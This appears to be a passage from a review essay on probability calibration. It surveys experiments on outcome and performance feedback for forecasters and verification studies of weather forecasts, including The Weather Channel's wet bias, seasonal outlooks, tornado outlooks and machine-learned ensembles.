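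If outcomes stop arriving, the setting stays at its last value. Suppose the ranges miss 10% of the time when the last outcome arrives, and the weather then becomes more variable, so they miss 30%. With feedback, the method would start widening the ranges after the first few extra misses. Without it, the ranges will keep missing 30% of the time for as long as the new conditions last, and forecasters can't detect the problem from the ranges alone. Dawid's theorem and Foster and Vohra's method also need a continuing supply of outcomes.

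Weather forecasters keep receiving outcome feedback, but people in training experiments usually don't. Lichtenstein and Fischhoff's trainees took their follow-up test months after their last feedback, and no theorem guaranteed that they would still be calibrated.

In *Online Conformal Prediction Beyond Feedback*, Skalse, Pona and colleagues (2026) studied a system that must, on each case, either make a prediction without ever receiving feedback on it or request the correct answer. For example, a safety monitor for a language model might judge a message itself or pass it to a human reviewer. Their method requests answers at random, and over T cases it needs them for a share of about 1/∛T, which is one in ten for 1,000 cases and one in a hundred for a million. It guarantees that any shortfall in average coverage below the target shrinks at the same rate.

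The physicians who overestimated pneumonia had a similar problem in their ordinary work, since they didn't X-ray every patient with a cough. If they had X-rayed only the patients who looked most ill, they would have learned little about the others. They would have learned how often their estimates were right if they had X-rayed a small random sample of all the patients.

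## Comparing kinds of feedback, 1987 to 2025

People often gained nothing from learning outcomes, although in theory an ideal forecaster can learn all she needs from them. Fischer (1982), in *Scoring-rule feedback and the overconfidence syndrome in subjective probability forecasting*, had people make probability forecasts of 40 students' first-year college grades from their gender, test scores and school grades. Learning the outcome after each forecast had no effect on the quality of their forecasts. Performance feedback looked more promising, because Lichtenstein and Fischhoff's trainees had improved after seeing their calibration curves once. From the late 1980s, researchers began to compare different kinds of feedback and measure what each one changed.

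### When outcomes change confidence

In 1987 Hal Arkes and three colleagues found that a small amount of outcome feedback had a large effect. They gave participants five practice questions that looked easy but were hard, then told half of them how they had done. Stone and Opel report that on the next 30 questions, participants without feedback were overconfident, while those with feedback tended to be slightly underconfident.

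Surprise seems to have affected how much feedback changed people's confidence. Pulford and Colman (1997) report in *Overconfidence* that confidence fell most among people who thought they were doing well and found out that they were not. It changed less among people who already knew they were doing badly. The surprised participants learned from the practice questions that they had been too sure, but five questions are too few to measure by how much. Someone who gets 60% of such questions right in the long run has about a one in three chance of getting two or fewer right out of five.

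In their own experiment, Pulford and Colman asked 150 students 20 trivia questions each, with no answers to choose from. Some students got only hard questions, some only medium ones and some only easy ones, and half of each group heard the correct answer after every question. This feedback had no significant effect, although Pulford and Colman had expected it to work best under these conditions because it would give each student a consistent message. On hard questions the students were right 21% of the time with an average confidence of 28.5%, and on easy questions 79% of the time with an average confidence of 68%. Students who have to produce an answer themselves can often tell when they don't know it, so they may have learned little from the feedback.

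Outcome feedback can make overconfidence worse. Stone and Opel cite a 1997 study by Lazar Stankov and John Crawford in which this happened on a vocabulary test, presumably because people thought they were doing better than they were. In a 1997 experiment by William Petrusic and Joseph Baranski, outcome feedback improved calibration on a difficult task but not on an easy one. Stone and Opel suggest that outcome feedback reduces overconfidence only if it gives people an accurate idea of how well they are doing overall. In that case it works as rough performance feedback.

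Gideon Keren attributed the good calibration of expert bridge players to the fact that they judged related events. Experiments support this only in part. In 1993 Anders Winman and Peter Juslin asked people which of two causes of death was more common among Swedes. With feedback, people's initial overconfidence disappeared by the fourth of six blocks of questions, but without feedback it lasted throughout. In a 1996 experiment, Subbotin asked people which of two European capitals or countries was larger. Feedback reduced their underconfidence on easy pairs, but not their overconfidence on hard ones. When the questions were unrelated, feedback had no effect at any level of difficulty.

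Keren found in 1988 that feedback did not reduce overconfidence on general-knowledge questions that were unrelated to one another. But it also failed to correct underconfidence on a visual task in which people repeatedly judged whether a gap was on the left or the right. Those judgments were very similar, so related questions are not enough to make outcome feedback work.

### Football games and share prices

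A direct comparison needs several kinds of feedback in one experiment. Benson and Önkal (1992), in *The effects of feedback and training on the performance of probability forecasters*, had people make 55 forecasts of American college football games in each of four sessions. Before each of the last three sessions, the forecasters received one of four kinds of feedback:

- Outcome feedback consisted of the results of the games.
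- Calibration feedback compared the forecasters' probabilities with how often they had been right.
- Resolution feedback told them how well their probabilities separated one kind of outcome from the other.
- Covariance feedback used another way of dividing up the Brier score, which Yates had proposed. It includes the slope, the difference between the average probability given to things that happened and to things that did not.

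Only calibration feedback clearly helped, improving calibration and reducing the forecasters' tendency to state probabilities that were too high. Outcome feedback had very little effect, and the other two kinds were not much better. Resolution feedback, for instance, contained no information about which team would win.

Benson and Önkal's forecasters improved in a single step, between the second and third sessions. Lichtenstein and Fischhoff's trainees improved after their first feedback, but they had answered 200 questions by then. If 55 forecasts are spread evenly over six probabilities from 50% to 100%, each point on the calibration curve represents only about nine forecasts, and chance will often move it by 10 to 15 percentage points. Benson and Önkal's forecasters may have needed a second set of results before the pattern was clear enough to act on.

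All three kinds of performance feedback also led people to replace finely graded probabilities such as 73% with round ones such as 70%. Those who received calibration or resolution feedback used fewer different numbers. Everyone received some feedback, so the experiment can't show how much the forecasters would have changed through practice alone.

Onkal and Muradoğlu (1995), in *Effects of feedback on probabilistic forecasts of stock prices*, repeated the comparison using stocks on the Istanbul exchange. Over four weeks, 68 business students forecast the weekly price changes of 34 companies by dividing 100% among six ranges, from a fall of more than 10% to a rise of more than 10%. One group saw only the closing prices. A second group also saw each price change marked beside their own forecasts. A third group received all of this plus their overall and calibration scores, and a comparison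 of the average probability they gave each range with how often price changes had landed in that range.

The table shows each group's median scores and those of an imaginary forecaster who gives all six ranges equal probabilities every week. The Brier scores are higher than those for rain because they add up the squared errors for six ranges.

| | Calibration error, week 1 | Week 2 | Week 4 | Brier score, week 1 | Week 4 |
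|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Closing prices | 0.061 | 0.369 | 0.035 | 0.873 | 0.882 |
| Price changes beside own forecasts | 0.088 | 0.373 | 0.030 | 0.914 | 0.891 |
| Price changes and performance feedback | 0.078 | 0.365 | 0.029 | 0.887 | 0.818 |
| Equal probabilities | 0.079 | 0.127 | 0.057 | 0.833 | 0.833 |

Onkal and Muradoğlu conclude that all three kinds of feedback improved calibration. But the market could account for part of the gain, because the calibration error of the imaginary forecaster, who learns nothing, also fell from 0.079 to 0.057. The market's effect was clearer in the second week, when calibration became much worse in all three groups. A forecaster who repeated the first week's pattern of price changes would have had an error of 0.360, almost as large as theirs.

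The Brier scores are better evidence for performance feedback. Only the group that received it had a significantly better score in the last week than in the first, and only this group ended up with a better score than equal probabilities would have earned, though the difference was small (0.818 against 0.833). The students would have needed to know more about the companies or the market to do much better.

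### Calibration and discrimination need different training

Environmental feedback, which teaches people about the subject, should improve discrimination. In an experiment Lichtenstein and Fischhoff published in 1977, people studied samples of European and American handwriting before judging which was which. They got 71% right, compared with 51% for people who had not studied the samples, and their discrimination was better.

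They were also better calibrated, but Lichtenstein and Fischhoff attributed this to the hard-easy effect, because the training had made the questions easier, rather than to any new skill in judging confidence.

Stone and Opel designed their experiment to avoid this problem. They showed slides of artworks from four periods, from classical to impressionist, to 84 students who knew little about art history. The students judged 100 slides before training and another 100 afterwards. Students in an earlier test had found half the slides in each set hard and the other half easier. If a lecture only made the questions easier, without teaching people how sure to be, overconfidence should fall on the hard slides but turn into underconfidence on the easier ones.

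For each slide, the students gave the probability, from 0 to 100%, that the work came from the later of two named periods. Most earlier researchers had asked people to choose an answer and say how sure they were, which can hide good discrimination. Suppose a student says 75% for half the slides and 25% for the other half, and the works in those halves come from the later period 75% and 25% of the time. She has discriminated well, but if she had to choose a period and state her confidence, she would say 75% every time, and her resolution score would be zero.

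Between the two sets of slides, 29 students saw their own calibration curves and discussed them with an experimenter for two to five minutes. The experimenter stressed avoiding extreme probabilities where appropriate. Another 30 heard a half-hour lecture on the features of each period and practised on 20 slides. The remaining 25 did an unrelated task. The table gives the results before and after training, with overconfidence in percentage points.

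| | Calibration curve | Lecture | No training |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Hard slides** | | | |
| Correct | 56% → 58% | 57% → 71% | 58% → 60% |
| Overconfidence | 19 → 11 | 18 → 18 | 19 → 17 |
| Resolution | 0.048 → 0.039 | 0.054 → 0.092 | 0.055 → 0.056 |
| Brier score | 0.293 → 0.259 | 0.287 → 0.233 | 0.286 → 0.273 |
| **Easy slides** | | | |
| Correct | 73% → 75% | 74% → 81% | 75% → 79% |
| Overconfidence | 4 → −2 | 4 → 11 | 5 → 2 |
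| Resolution | 0.106 → 0.116 | 0.109 → 0.141 | 0.112 → 0.135 |
| Brier score | 0.187 → 0.176 | 0.177 → 0.152 | 0.175 → 0.153 |

On the hard slides, the calibration curve reduced overconfidence without improving discrimination, and the lecture improved discrimination without reducing overconfidence. The results for the easy slides are less clear because the untrained students also improved. Neither the fall in overconfidence after the calibration curve nor the rise in resolution after the lecture was significantly larger than the change without training.

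The lecture significantly increased overconfidence on the easy slides. The students' average confidence, calculated by adding overconfidence to the share of correct answers, rose from about 78% to 92%, while their accuracy rose by only 7 points. Stone and Opel think the handout contributed, because it listed the features of each period as if they were firm rules. The students knew they had learned something but could not tell how much. People in the handwriting study had to work out their own rules from examples, so they may have expected less of those rules.

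Information can increase confidence even when it barely improves accuracy. In a 1965 study by Stuart Oskamp, clinical psychologists and students read more and more about a man called Joseph Kidd and answered questions about him. Their confidence rose as they read, but their accuracy hardly changed.

Even so, the lecture did more for the students' overall accuracy than the calibration curve. Someone who answered 50% for every slide would have a Brier score of 0.25, and on the hard slides only the students who heard the lecture did better than that. These students became more like forecaster C, who is discriminating but overconfident, while the students who saw their calibration curves became more like the cautious forecaster A. Stone and Opel recommend giving trainees both kinds of feedback.

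An earlier experiment seemed to contradict this division. In 1988 Gail Sharp, Brian Cutler and Steven Penrod gave people detailed feedback on their answers to general-knowledge questions over four weeks. The feedback improved discrimination but not calibration. Stone and Opel doubt that discrimination really improved. The participants left more than a third of the questions blank, so each person made few judgments. The feedback may also have led them to use a wider range of probabilities, which can raise the resolution score by itself.

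The Istanbul experiment is a more awkward exception. In the group with performance feedback, the slope doubled from 0.016 to 0.032, a significant improvement in discrimination. But this group also saw each price change beside its own forecasts, and even after the improvement, the average probability it gave to the range that occurred was only about three percentage points higher than the average it gave to the other ranges.

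### Making feedback harder to ignore

Performance feedback does not always work, even on calibration. Sieck and Arkes (2005), in *The Recalcitrance of Overconfidence and its Contribution to Decision Aid Neglect*, asked people to imagine that they were new lawyers predicting the opinions of possible jurors. The jurors were real people who had answered a national survey in 1993. From five facts about each juror, such as age and how often they attended religious services, participants judged whether the juror thought that a terminally ill patient should be allowed to end their own life, and gave the probability that this judgment was right.

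Many participants in Sieck and Arkes's studies could click a button to see a statistical equation's prediction, which was right about three-quarters of the time. People may consult such an aid too rarely because they overrate their own judgment. To test this, the researchers needed a way to reduce overconfidence, and they succeeded only on their third attempt.

In the first experiment, 114 students judged 120 jurors and then another 60 as a test. Half the students received outcome feedback during the first set. Among students who could not use the equation, overconfidence on the test was 13 points with feedback and 15 without it. Among those who could, it was 11 points with feedback and 12 without it. None of these differences was significant.

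The feedback did make students more modest about their overall record, although they did not apply this modesty to their judgments of individual jurors. After the test, Sieck and Arkes asked the students with access to the equation how often they had been right when they disagreed with it. Students without feedback estimated 61%, and those with feedback estimated 49%. The true figure was about 25% for both groups.

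The second experiment used 148 paid participants, all of whom received outcome feedback and could use the equation. Before the test, some saw a bar graph comparing their average confidence with their share of correct answers, and had to say whether it showed overconfidence, underconfidence or good calibration. This did not help either, and overconfidence was between 6 and 8 points in every group. Sieck and Arkes suggest that some people may have dismissed the first set of jurors as unusually tricky, and that others may have ignored the graph.

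The third experiment made the graph harder to ignore. The 75 students had to type in from memory their average confidence, their share of correct answers, which way they should adjust their confidence and by how much. The computer didn't let them continue until they had entered everything correctly. The equation became available only after this feedback.

| | No feedback | Enhanced feedback |
|---|---|---|
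| Trials on which students looked at the equation | 48% | 68% |
| Correct answers | 64% | 68% |
| Average confidence | 74% | 74% |
| Overconfidence | 10 points | 6 points |

Overconfidence fell because the students consulted the equation more often and got more answers right, while their average confidence stayed the same. The students also saw the equation's own probabilities, which averaged about 75% and may have kept their confidence up.

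A smaller check without the equation tested the feedback by itself. Average confidence was 71.1% with the enhanced feedback and 74.6% without it, while the share of correct answers was similar. The difference in confidence was significant only on a one-sided test for a fall. People who had just typed in the exact size of their error were still about 13 points overconfident.

### Bigger samples and shorter training

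More recent experiments have tested whether feedback that is quick and easy to provide can work without an experimenter to explain it. Niu (2021), in *Outcome feedback reduces over-forecasting of inflation and overconfidence in forecasts*, reports two experiments on whether the effect of feedback lasts and how much feedback people need. Participants saw ten years of inflation figures for an unnamed country. They forecast the next year's figure and gave the probability that their forecast was within 20% of the true one. They did this for 20 countries, and the feedback groups learned the true figures only during the first ten.

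Among the 87 people analyzed in the first experiment, overconfidence was about 9 points lower with feedback than without. The gap was clearest in the second half, over the last ten countries, when nobody received feedback, so people had not merely been trying harder because they knew they would see the answer. With practice, people who had never received feedback grew more confident without forecasting any better, while those who had received it did not grow more confident.

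The second experiment, with 388 people in the analysis, varied how often people received feedback. Some received it after every forecast, some after every second forecast and some after every fifth. Overconfidence was about 5 points lower with feedback than without it, and people who received feedback twice did as well as those who received it ten times. Niu concludes that people learn about their bias from feedback, and that repeating the feedback adds nothing.

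Everyone completed the second half straight after the first, so the experiments show only that these gains lasted for minutes after the feedback ended. Even with feedback, people's probabilities in the second experiment had a Brier score of about 0.30, worse than the 0.25 they would have received for always saying 50%.

*Automated calibration training for forecasters* (Stone, Luu and colleagues, 2023) reports two experiments in which a computer gave the personal feedback that an experimenter had given in the art study. People predicted the results of baseball games in one experiment, and in the other, whether players in a version of blackjack would go over the limit and lose. The training lowered people's confidence. In the blackjack experiment, where the researchers had more control over the task, it also reduced overconfidence and improved calibration.

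Training with an app had a similar effect on forecasts about college football. In *Calibration training for improving probabilistic judgments using an interactive app*, Gruetzemacher, Lee and Paradice (2023) followed 153 business students who made 52 forecasts over 11 weeks. Less than half an hour of the more challenging version of the training modestly reduced overconfidence and improved calibration. The researchers describe the study as exploratory, and the result comes from comparing students matched on other characteristics.

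The largest of these tests found that feedback did not improve calibration. *Calibration Feedback With the Practical Scoring Rule Does Not Improve Calibration* (Martin and Mandel, 2025) describes two experiments, with 610 and 871 people. Participants chose the more populous of two urban areas and stated their confidence. A control group received no feedback. A second group learned after each question whether they were right, and after each block what share of their answers had been right. A third group also received a score for each answer, and learned after each block how overconfident or underconfident they had been. The score came from the "Practical" rule, a version of a logarithmic scoring rule designed to be easier to understand.

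Neither kind of feedback improved calibration. More open-minded thinkers were better calibrated overall, but they did not improve more than others.

This result deserves a lot of weight because the study was large. The art study had about 30 people in each group, and in groups that small, chance can make an ineffective method look useful. Small studies are also more likely to be published if they find an effect. But the larger study also gave weaker feedback than the most successful experiments did. Stone and Opel's students went through their calibration curves with an experimenter, and most could repeat the advice afterwards. Martin and Mandel note that the methods known to work usually involve intensive sessions with experienced instructors, such as the course that Mandel and Megan Kelly tested with intelligence analysts. Together, these findings suggest that a score and a summary on a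 screen do not reliably improve calibration on their own.

### A correction or better self-knowledge

When feedback works, it may teach people to apply a correction, such as "take a few points off whatever I was going to say", or to monitor their own knowledge, so that they become less sure of their weak answers and stay sure of their strong ones. Monitoring would be more valuable, because it would still help when the questions became harder or easier.

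Comparing the hard and easy art slides helps tell the two apart. After the students had seen their calibration curves, their average confidence fell by similar amounts on both, from 75% to 69% on hard slides and from 77% to 72% on easy ones. If they had learned to monitor their knowledge, it should have fallen mainly on the hard slides, where they had been far more overconfident. Even after training, their confidence was only 3 or 4 points higher on the easy slides, although they got 16 points more of them right. The calibration plots show that they lowered their confidence by mostly staying between 30% and 70%. They seldom chose 0% or 100%, which students in the other two groups chose more often than any other probabilities.

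The inflation forecasts show the same pattern, since feedback reduced overconfidence by about as much for countries that were hard to forecast as for those that were easy. Longer practice does not seem to change this pattern. In 2022 Nadia Haddara and Dobromir Rahnev reported two experiments with 518 people, about half of whom received feedback after every trial of a visual task. Feedback improved their calibration, but even after seven days of training it had not made them better at the task or at telling their right answers from their wrong ones.

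A simple correction would also explain why improvement tends to come in one step and why two rounds of feedback can do as much as ten.

There is some evidence for monitoring. In Sieck and Arkes's second experiment, some participants had to stop several times to consider whether they had been right at least half the time when they disagreed with the equation. On the later test, their probabilities separated right answers from wrong ones better, and their Brier scores improved, although their overconfidence did not change. But these participants also looked at the equation more often, and it showed a probability for each juror, so the better separation may have come from the equation.

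Pulford and Colman's students also seem to have monitored themselves. On the hard questions, calibration improved in the later blocks whether or not students were told the answers, presumably because they noticed how often they were struggling. They may instead have lost confidence in general. These students had only hard questions, so there is no way to tell whether they would have stayed confident on easy ones.

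The evidence therefore favours a correction, but it can't be as simple as subtracting a number. Participants in Sieck and Arkes's second experiment had the number in front of them but did not use it. People also have to believe that their past errors are relevant to their next answers, and the more successful methods may work partly by persuading them of this. Once persuaded, they seem to apply the correction whether or not it suits the question. The students had been only 4 points overconfident on the easy art slides, and their new caution left them slightly underconfident.

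## Weather forecasters under harder conditions, 1990s to 2026

Weather forecasters, too, can learn a level of confidence that no longer fits when the questions change. Their good record from 1965 to 1984 came mostly from experienced staff in a public service forecasting rain for the next two days. Later studies cover forecasts that lacked one or more of those advantages.

### Seasonal outlooks in a warmer climate

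The Climate Prediction Center, part of the US National Weather Service, issues outlooks for the coming month and for 13 overlapping three-month seasons, the last of which begins about a year ahead. For temperature, forecasters divide 100% probability among "cool", "near normal" and "warm". In the 1990s they defined these categories so that each had occurred a third of the time from 1961 to 1990. A forecaster with no information about a season would therefore give each category one-third. A forecaster who thought warm more likely might give it one-half, near normal one-third and cool one-sixth.

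*Diagnostic Verification of the Climate Prediction Center Long-Lead Outlooks, 1995–98* (Wilks, 2000) evaluates four years of these outlooks for 102 areas of the United States. The period was warmer and wetter than the baseline, and the forecasters had not allowed for this. The table shows the outlooks for warm seasons beginning about two weeks after the forecast, with frequencies calculated from Wilks's averages and biases.

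| Season | Average stated chance of "warm" | How often it was warm |
|---|---|---|
| Winter | 36% | 65% |
| Spring | 35% | 34% |
| Summer | 34% | 46% |
| Autumn | 33% | 48% |
| All | 35% | 49% |

The outlooks still separated likelier warm seasons from less likely ones. According to the straight line that Wilks fitted to the results, seasons given a one-third chance of being warm turned out warm about 46% of the time, and those given a one-half chance did so about 76% of the time. The forecasters underestimated the chance of warmth, and they were also too cautious, since the actual frequencies varied more than their probabilities did.

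By a rough calculation from these figures, the forecasts of warmth had a Brier score of about 0.26. Always stating one-third would have scored 0.27, so the forecasters' knowledge helped a little. Always stating 49%, the observed frequency, would have scored 0.25, but nobody knew that frequency in advance.

The precipitation outlooks were too dry. For seasons beginning within about three months, the average stated chance of a wet season was 34%, but wet seasons occurred about 46% of the time. Discrimination was also weaker than for temperature, and much of the discrimination came from periods when the eastern tropical Pacific was unusually warm, as during El Niño. In the north-central and north-eastern states, wet or dry seasons mostly occurred less often when their stated chance was higher, and Wilks judged those forecasts probably useless for any purpose.

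Wilks compares a user of the outlooks to a gambler who doesn't know that one of two dice has an extra six in place of its three. The average throw is then 7.5, while the gambler's calculations assume 7. Someone who knows about the die can correct the calculations, and Wilks gives a formula for correcting the outlooks:

corrected probability = a × (stated probability − average stated probability) + observed frequency

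The last term removes the overall bias, and a value of *a* above 1 spreads out probabilities that are too cautious. Like any recalibration, this works only if later forecasts have the same faults, and here the faults varied by season. Adding 14 points to every forecast of warmth would have left the winter forecasts about 15 points too low and made the nearly perfect spring forecasts about 15 points too high.

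Seasonal forecasters also received much less feedback than forecasters of daily rain. They had to wait more than three months for the result of even the nearest seasonal outlook. The results for the 102 areas were not independent of one another, because a typical national map had three or fewer major features. Four years of outlooks therefore gave forecasters few independent results for telling a changed climate from a run of warm winters.

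### Rain forecasts from a commercial broadcaster

A company that sells weather information has reason to care about how its audience reacts as well as how accurate its forecasts are. Bickel and Kim (2008), in *Verification of The Weather Channel Probability of Precipitation Forecasts*, collected 169,163 daytime rain forecasts from the US broadcaster The Weather Channel's website between November 2004 and January 2006. The forecasts covered 42 places and ran from the same day to nine days ahead.

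The same-day forecasts were well calibrated from 40% to 90% but much too high near the bottom of the scale. The Weather Channel gave a 20% chance of rain 4,930 times, and it rained on only 5.5% of those occasions. The bias was worse in the warmer half of the year, when the average same-day forecast was 26% and rain fell 18% of the time.

Such a bias can leave users worse off even if they dislike getting wet. Suppose carrying an umbrella is a $1 nuisance and getting soaked is a $10 one, so the umbrella is worth carrying whenever the chance of rain is above 10%. Over 100 days with a 20% forecast, someone who believes the forecast will carry the umbrella every day, at a total cost of $100. Leaving it at home would have cost about $55.

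Nate Silver argues that The Weather Channel exaggerated the chance of rain on purpose. In a passage from his book *The Signal and the Noise* that Econlib reproduces, he explains that people curse a forecaster when unexpected rain ruins a picnic but treat unexpected sunshine as a bonus. Bruce Rose, a meteorologist at the company, told Silver that with "zero bias in precipitation, we'd probably be in trouble". ForecastWatch's *Best Sellers* (2019) gives the same motive for what it calls a "wet bias". ForecastWatch is Eric Floehr's company, and Silver had consulted Floehr's analysis.

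Rose had also explained the forecasting process to Bickel and Kim, who suggested a more mundane cause. Forecasters edited descriptions rather than the probabilities themselves, for example changing "partly cloudy" to "isolated thunder". Software then made the smallest change to the underlying numbers that would fit the new description. Any probability up to 29% counted as dry, so the software seemed to treat all dry probabilities as nearly equivalent. That could explain why the errors were concentrated at low probabilities.

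Another of the company's rules should have made the forecasts too low. For the 12-hour day, the company used the highest chance of rain in any single hour. If two hours each have an independent 30% chance of rain, the chance of rain in at least one of them is 51%, but the rule gives 30%. Forecasters in St. Louis had made a similar mistake in the 1970s when they gave a whole city the probability of rain at its wettest gauge.

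Both explanations could be true, since a company may be slow to fix software errors that suit its audience. Rose's remark is good evidence that the company accepted the bias, but it doesn't show how much of it was intentional.

Bickel, Floehr and Kim (2011) report in *Comparing NWS PoP Forecasts to Third-Party Providers* that the company seldom forecast a 50% chance of rain because it thought users would take this as an admission of ignorance. But 50% is a strong statement where it rains on about 20% of days. In the earlier study, forecasts for eight days ahead gave a 60% chance 4,082 times and a 50% chance only 95 times.

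The 2011 study compared The Weather Channel with the National Weather Service and a third provider, using almost 13 million forecasts for 734 US stations between November 2008 and October 2010. The table shows how often it rained after The Weather Channel's forecasts for the south-eastern states. It comes from the University of Texas at Austin's *What's the chance of rain?*, which uses the same data.

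| Stated chance | 1 day ahead, April–September | 1 day ahead, October–March | 9 days ahead, April–September | 9 days ahead, October–March |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 3% | 2% | 17% | 14% |
| 10% | 5% | 6% | 22% | 17% |
| 20% | 12% | 13% | 26% | 21% |
| 30% | 26% | 32% | 28% | 23% |
| 40% | 47% | 51% | 31% | 27% |
| 50% | 57% | 63% | 30% | 32% |
| 60% | 67% | 71% | 36% | 40% |
| 70% | 86% | 87% | too few | too few |
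| 80% | 83% | 90% | too few | too few |

Low probabilities of rain in one-day-ahead forecasts were again too high, though by less than in the earlier same-day forecasts. It rained after about one in six forecasts of 0% made nine days ahead. Combining all lead times hides both errors. In the University of Texas at Austin figures for the central states, it rained after 18% of all "20%" forecasts, which looks almost perfect.

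The National Weather Service was more skilful than The Weather Channel. Its one-day forecasts improved on the base rate by 47% in the colder half of the year and 36% in the warmer half, compared with 42% and 33% for The Weather Channel. Part of the gap in the west arose because the Weather Service's forecasts there covered slightly earlier hours, but it also led in the north-east, where both covered the same hours.

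The Weather Service, however, had a dry bias. Three days ahead in the warmer months, its average forecast chance of rain was 16%, but it rained 22% of the time. Some of this bias came from how the website displayed forecasts. It never showed 0% and seldom showed 10%, so when no number appeared, Bickel and colleagues counted the forecast as 0%, as they thought most users would. They found that raising the one-day forecasts between 40% and 80% by five percentage points would have improved their calibration.

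Most of the Weather Service's probabilities were not well calibrated by a strict test, but with so many forecasts, even small errors are enough to fail it. If 10,000 independent forecasts each give a 50% chance of rain, it must rain between 48.7% and 51.3% of the time for them to pass. The test was even stricter in practice because one storm can bring rain to many stations, so the forecasts were not independent.

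Some commercial forecasts have a dry bias, so if viewers' irritation pushes forecasters towards predicting rain, it evidently doesn't do so everywhere. Brooks, Witt and Eilts (1997), in *Verification of Public Weather Forecasts Available Via the Media*, recorded forecasts in Oklahoma City for 14 months from January 1994. Two media sources gave numerical chances of rain up to seven days ahead, and both were too dry. Rain followed about 12% of their "0%" forecasts. At seven days, rain followed one source's "0%" forecasts slightly more often than its "20%" forecasts, and both sources would have scored better by stating the base rate every day.

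### Tornadoes, hail and damaging wind

The Storm Prediction Center, another part of the National Weather Service, forecasts events far rarer than rain. Its forecasters draw lines on a map showing the chance of a tornado within about 40 km of any point during the day. The lines mark 2%, 5%, 10%, 15%, 30%, 45% and 60%. Separate maps cover large hail and damaging wind.

In *Probabilistic Verification of Storm Prediction Center Convective Outlooks*, Herman, Nielsen and Schumacher examined 2,922 morning outlooks from 2009 to 2016. They laid a grid of points 80 km apart over the country and gave each point the probability of the innermost contour around it. The tornado probabilities were too low; tornadoes followed more than 10% of the 5% forecasts. The hail and wind probabilities were reasonably well calibrated, except that the 60% forecasts for damaging wind were too high.

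How well calibrated the forecasts appear depends on how one reads the map. A town just outside the 10% line has a forecast chance of 5% if each band has a single value, but nearly 10% if the risk rises smoothly from one line to the next. When Herman and colleagues used the smooth reading, the tornado forecasts came closer to the observed frequencies, while the hail and wind forecasts became too high. Overall accuracy still improved for all three, which suggests that users can learn more about where storms are likely from the smooth reading.

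Dean, Thompson and Smith, who worked at the center, reached a more favourable conclusion about tornadoes. In *Relating Convective Mode Information to SPC Tornado Outlook Verification*, they found "generally good reliability" in outlooks from 2006 to 2017. They included outlooks issued at every hour and compared each probability with the share of the forecast area that had a tornado nearby. Either difference in method, or the different years, could explain some of the disagreement.

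Dean and colleagues also found that most individual forecasts of 2% and 5% turned out too high, while a few turned out far too low. This can happen even when the forecasts are calibrated, because tornadoes come in outbreaks. Suppose a forecaster draws a 5% area containing 100 grid points on each of 20 days. No tornadoes occur on 18 of those days, but on each of the other two, tornadoes occur near 50 of the points. The overall frequency is 100 out of 2,000, exactly 5%, yet the forecast looks like a false alarm on nine days out of ten. A forecaster who adjusted to recent experience would lower the probabilities and be badly wrong in the next outbreak. Prompt results are therefore less instructive for tornadoes than for rain, and a summary has to cover several years to be of much use.

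Herman and colleagues found no clear trend in skill over the eight years they studied, although the forecasters could see the storm reports every day. Skill was highest in years with many storms, which makes gradual learning hard to detect. Earlier research covering several decades found a marked improvement, but the forecasters' tools also improved over that time.

### Students in a scored game

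Meteorology students at Rutgers University in New Jersey forecast rain and temperature once or twice a week in a game that is part of their course. The game deducts ten times the Brier score of each rain forecast, so a student who says 0% before a wet day loses 10 points. In *Experiences with a Probabilistic Forecasting Game for Meteorology Students*, Decker analysed 6,688 rain forecasts from 2010 and 2011.

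As a group, the students were quite well calibrated between 70% and 90%. They were too sure at the extremes, despite the instructor's warnings and the heavy penalty. It rained after 5% of their "0%" forecasts and stayed dry after 6% of their "100%" forecasts. In the middle of the scale they mostly underestimated the chance of rain, and it rained after 47% of their "30%" forecasts.

Decker suggests that students could begin by adding ten points to any probability they are considering between 20% and 60%, but this would make their New Brunswick forecasts worse. The combined curve hides opposite errors at the two places they forecast for. At the university's own weather station in New Brunswick, it rained after only 12% of the "50%" forecasts. At the second location, which the instructor picked for its difficulty, the probabilities were too low.

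The New Brunswick error may be partly due to a misunderstanding, since traces of rain do not count there and students may not have allowed for this. Lichtenstein and colleagues had found the same problem in the Hartford forecasts.

For temperature, students forecast a range. They lose one point for each degree of its width and four points for each degree by which the temperature falls outside it. Raising the top by a degree loses one point but saves about four if the temperature is above the range, so it improves the expected score until the chance of exceeding the top falls to one in four. The same reasoning applies to the lower end, so a 50% interval is best. Because temperatures are rounded to whole degrees, the ideal hit rate is somewhat higher, and the best students' ranges contained the temperature 60 to 65% of the time. Students near the bottom of the table mostly did badly because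 their ranges were too narrow.

Frederick Sanders's students had done well with similar forecasts in the 1950s, so inexperience alone doesn't explain these errors. Decker planned to show students their own calibration curves during the term, but left open whether this would help. The opposite errors at the two locations suggest that each student would need a separate curve for each location. With one or two rounds of forecasts a week, those curves would take a long time to become reliable.

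### Ensembles and machine-learned models

Many forecasts now begin with an ensemble, a set of model runs that differ slightly in their starting conditions or in the model itself. If rain falls in 15 of 50 runs, the simplest estimate of the chance of rain is 30%. In a well-calibrated ensemble, the real weather behaves like one more run. One way to check this is to compare the spread of the runs with the typical error of their average. If the spread is smaller, the ensemble is overconfident.

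Machine-learned models have become serious competitors to ensembles based on the equations of physics. Price, Sanchez-Gonzalez and colleagues (2025), in *Probabilistic weather forecasting with machine learning*, tested GenCast, a Google DeepMind model that learned from four decades of past weather and produces ensembles for up to 15 days ahead. On weather from 2019, which was not in its training data, GenCast scored better than the physics-based ensemble of the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts on 97% of 1,320 combinations of variable, height and lead time. The spread of its runs also matched the size of its errors well.

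The European Centre put its own machine-learned ensemble into regular use in July 2025. Its developers trained the model with a version of the continuous ranked probability score, which adds up the Brier scores for every possible threshold, such as the temperature staying below 10°C, below 11°C and so on. The score is proper, so training rewards a spread that reflects the real uncertainty in the forecast. But the training data come from the past, and good calibration on one recent year doesn't guarantee good calibration in weather unlike anything in the record.

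The GenCast comparison was between two models, so it can't show whether human forecasters still improve on the best guidance. The Weather Channel's older record suggests that they once did. Its forecasters seldom changed the guidance more than six days ahead, and in 2004–06 its forecasts were 5% better than the base rate at six days, no better at seven and 12% worse at eight. That drop is sharper than one would expect from the extra days alone, and Bickel and Kim credited the forecasters with adding considerable skill. But the forecasters had plenty to improve, because the guidance avoided 50% and gave a 60% chance of rain far too often. Researchers would have to repeat Murphy and Winkler's before-and-after test with today's guidance to find out whether forecasters can still add anything to a well-calibrated ensemble.

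## Whether training carries over to new questions, 1999 to 2025

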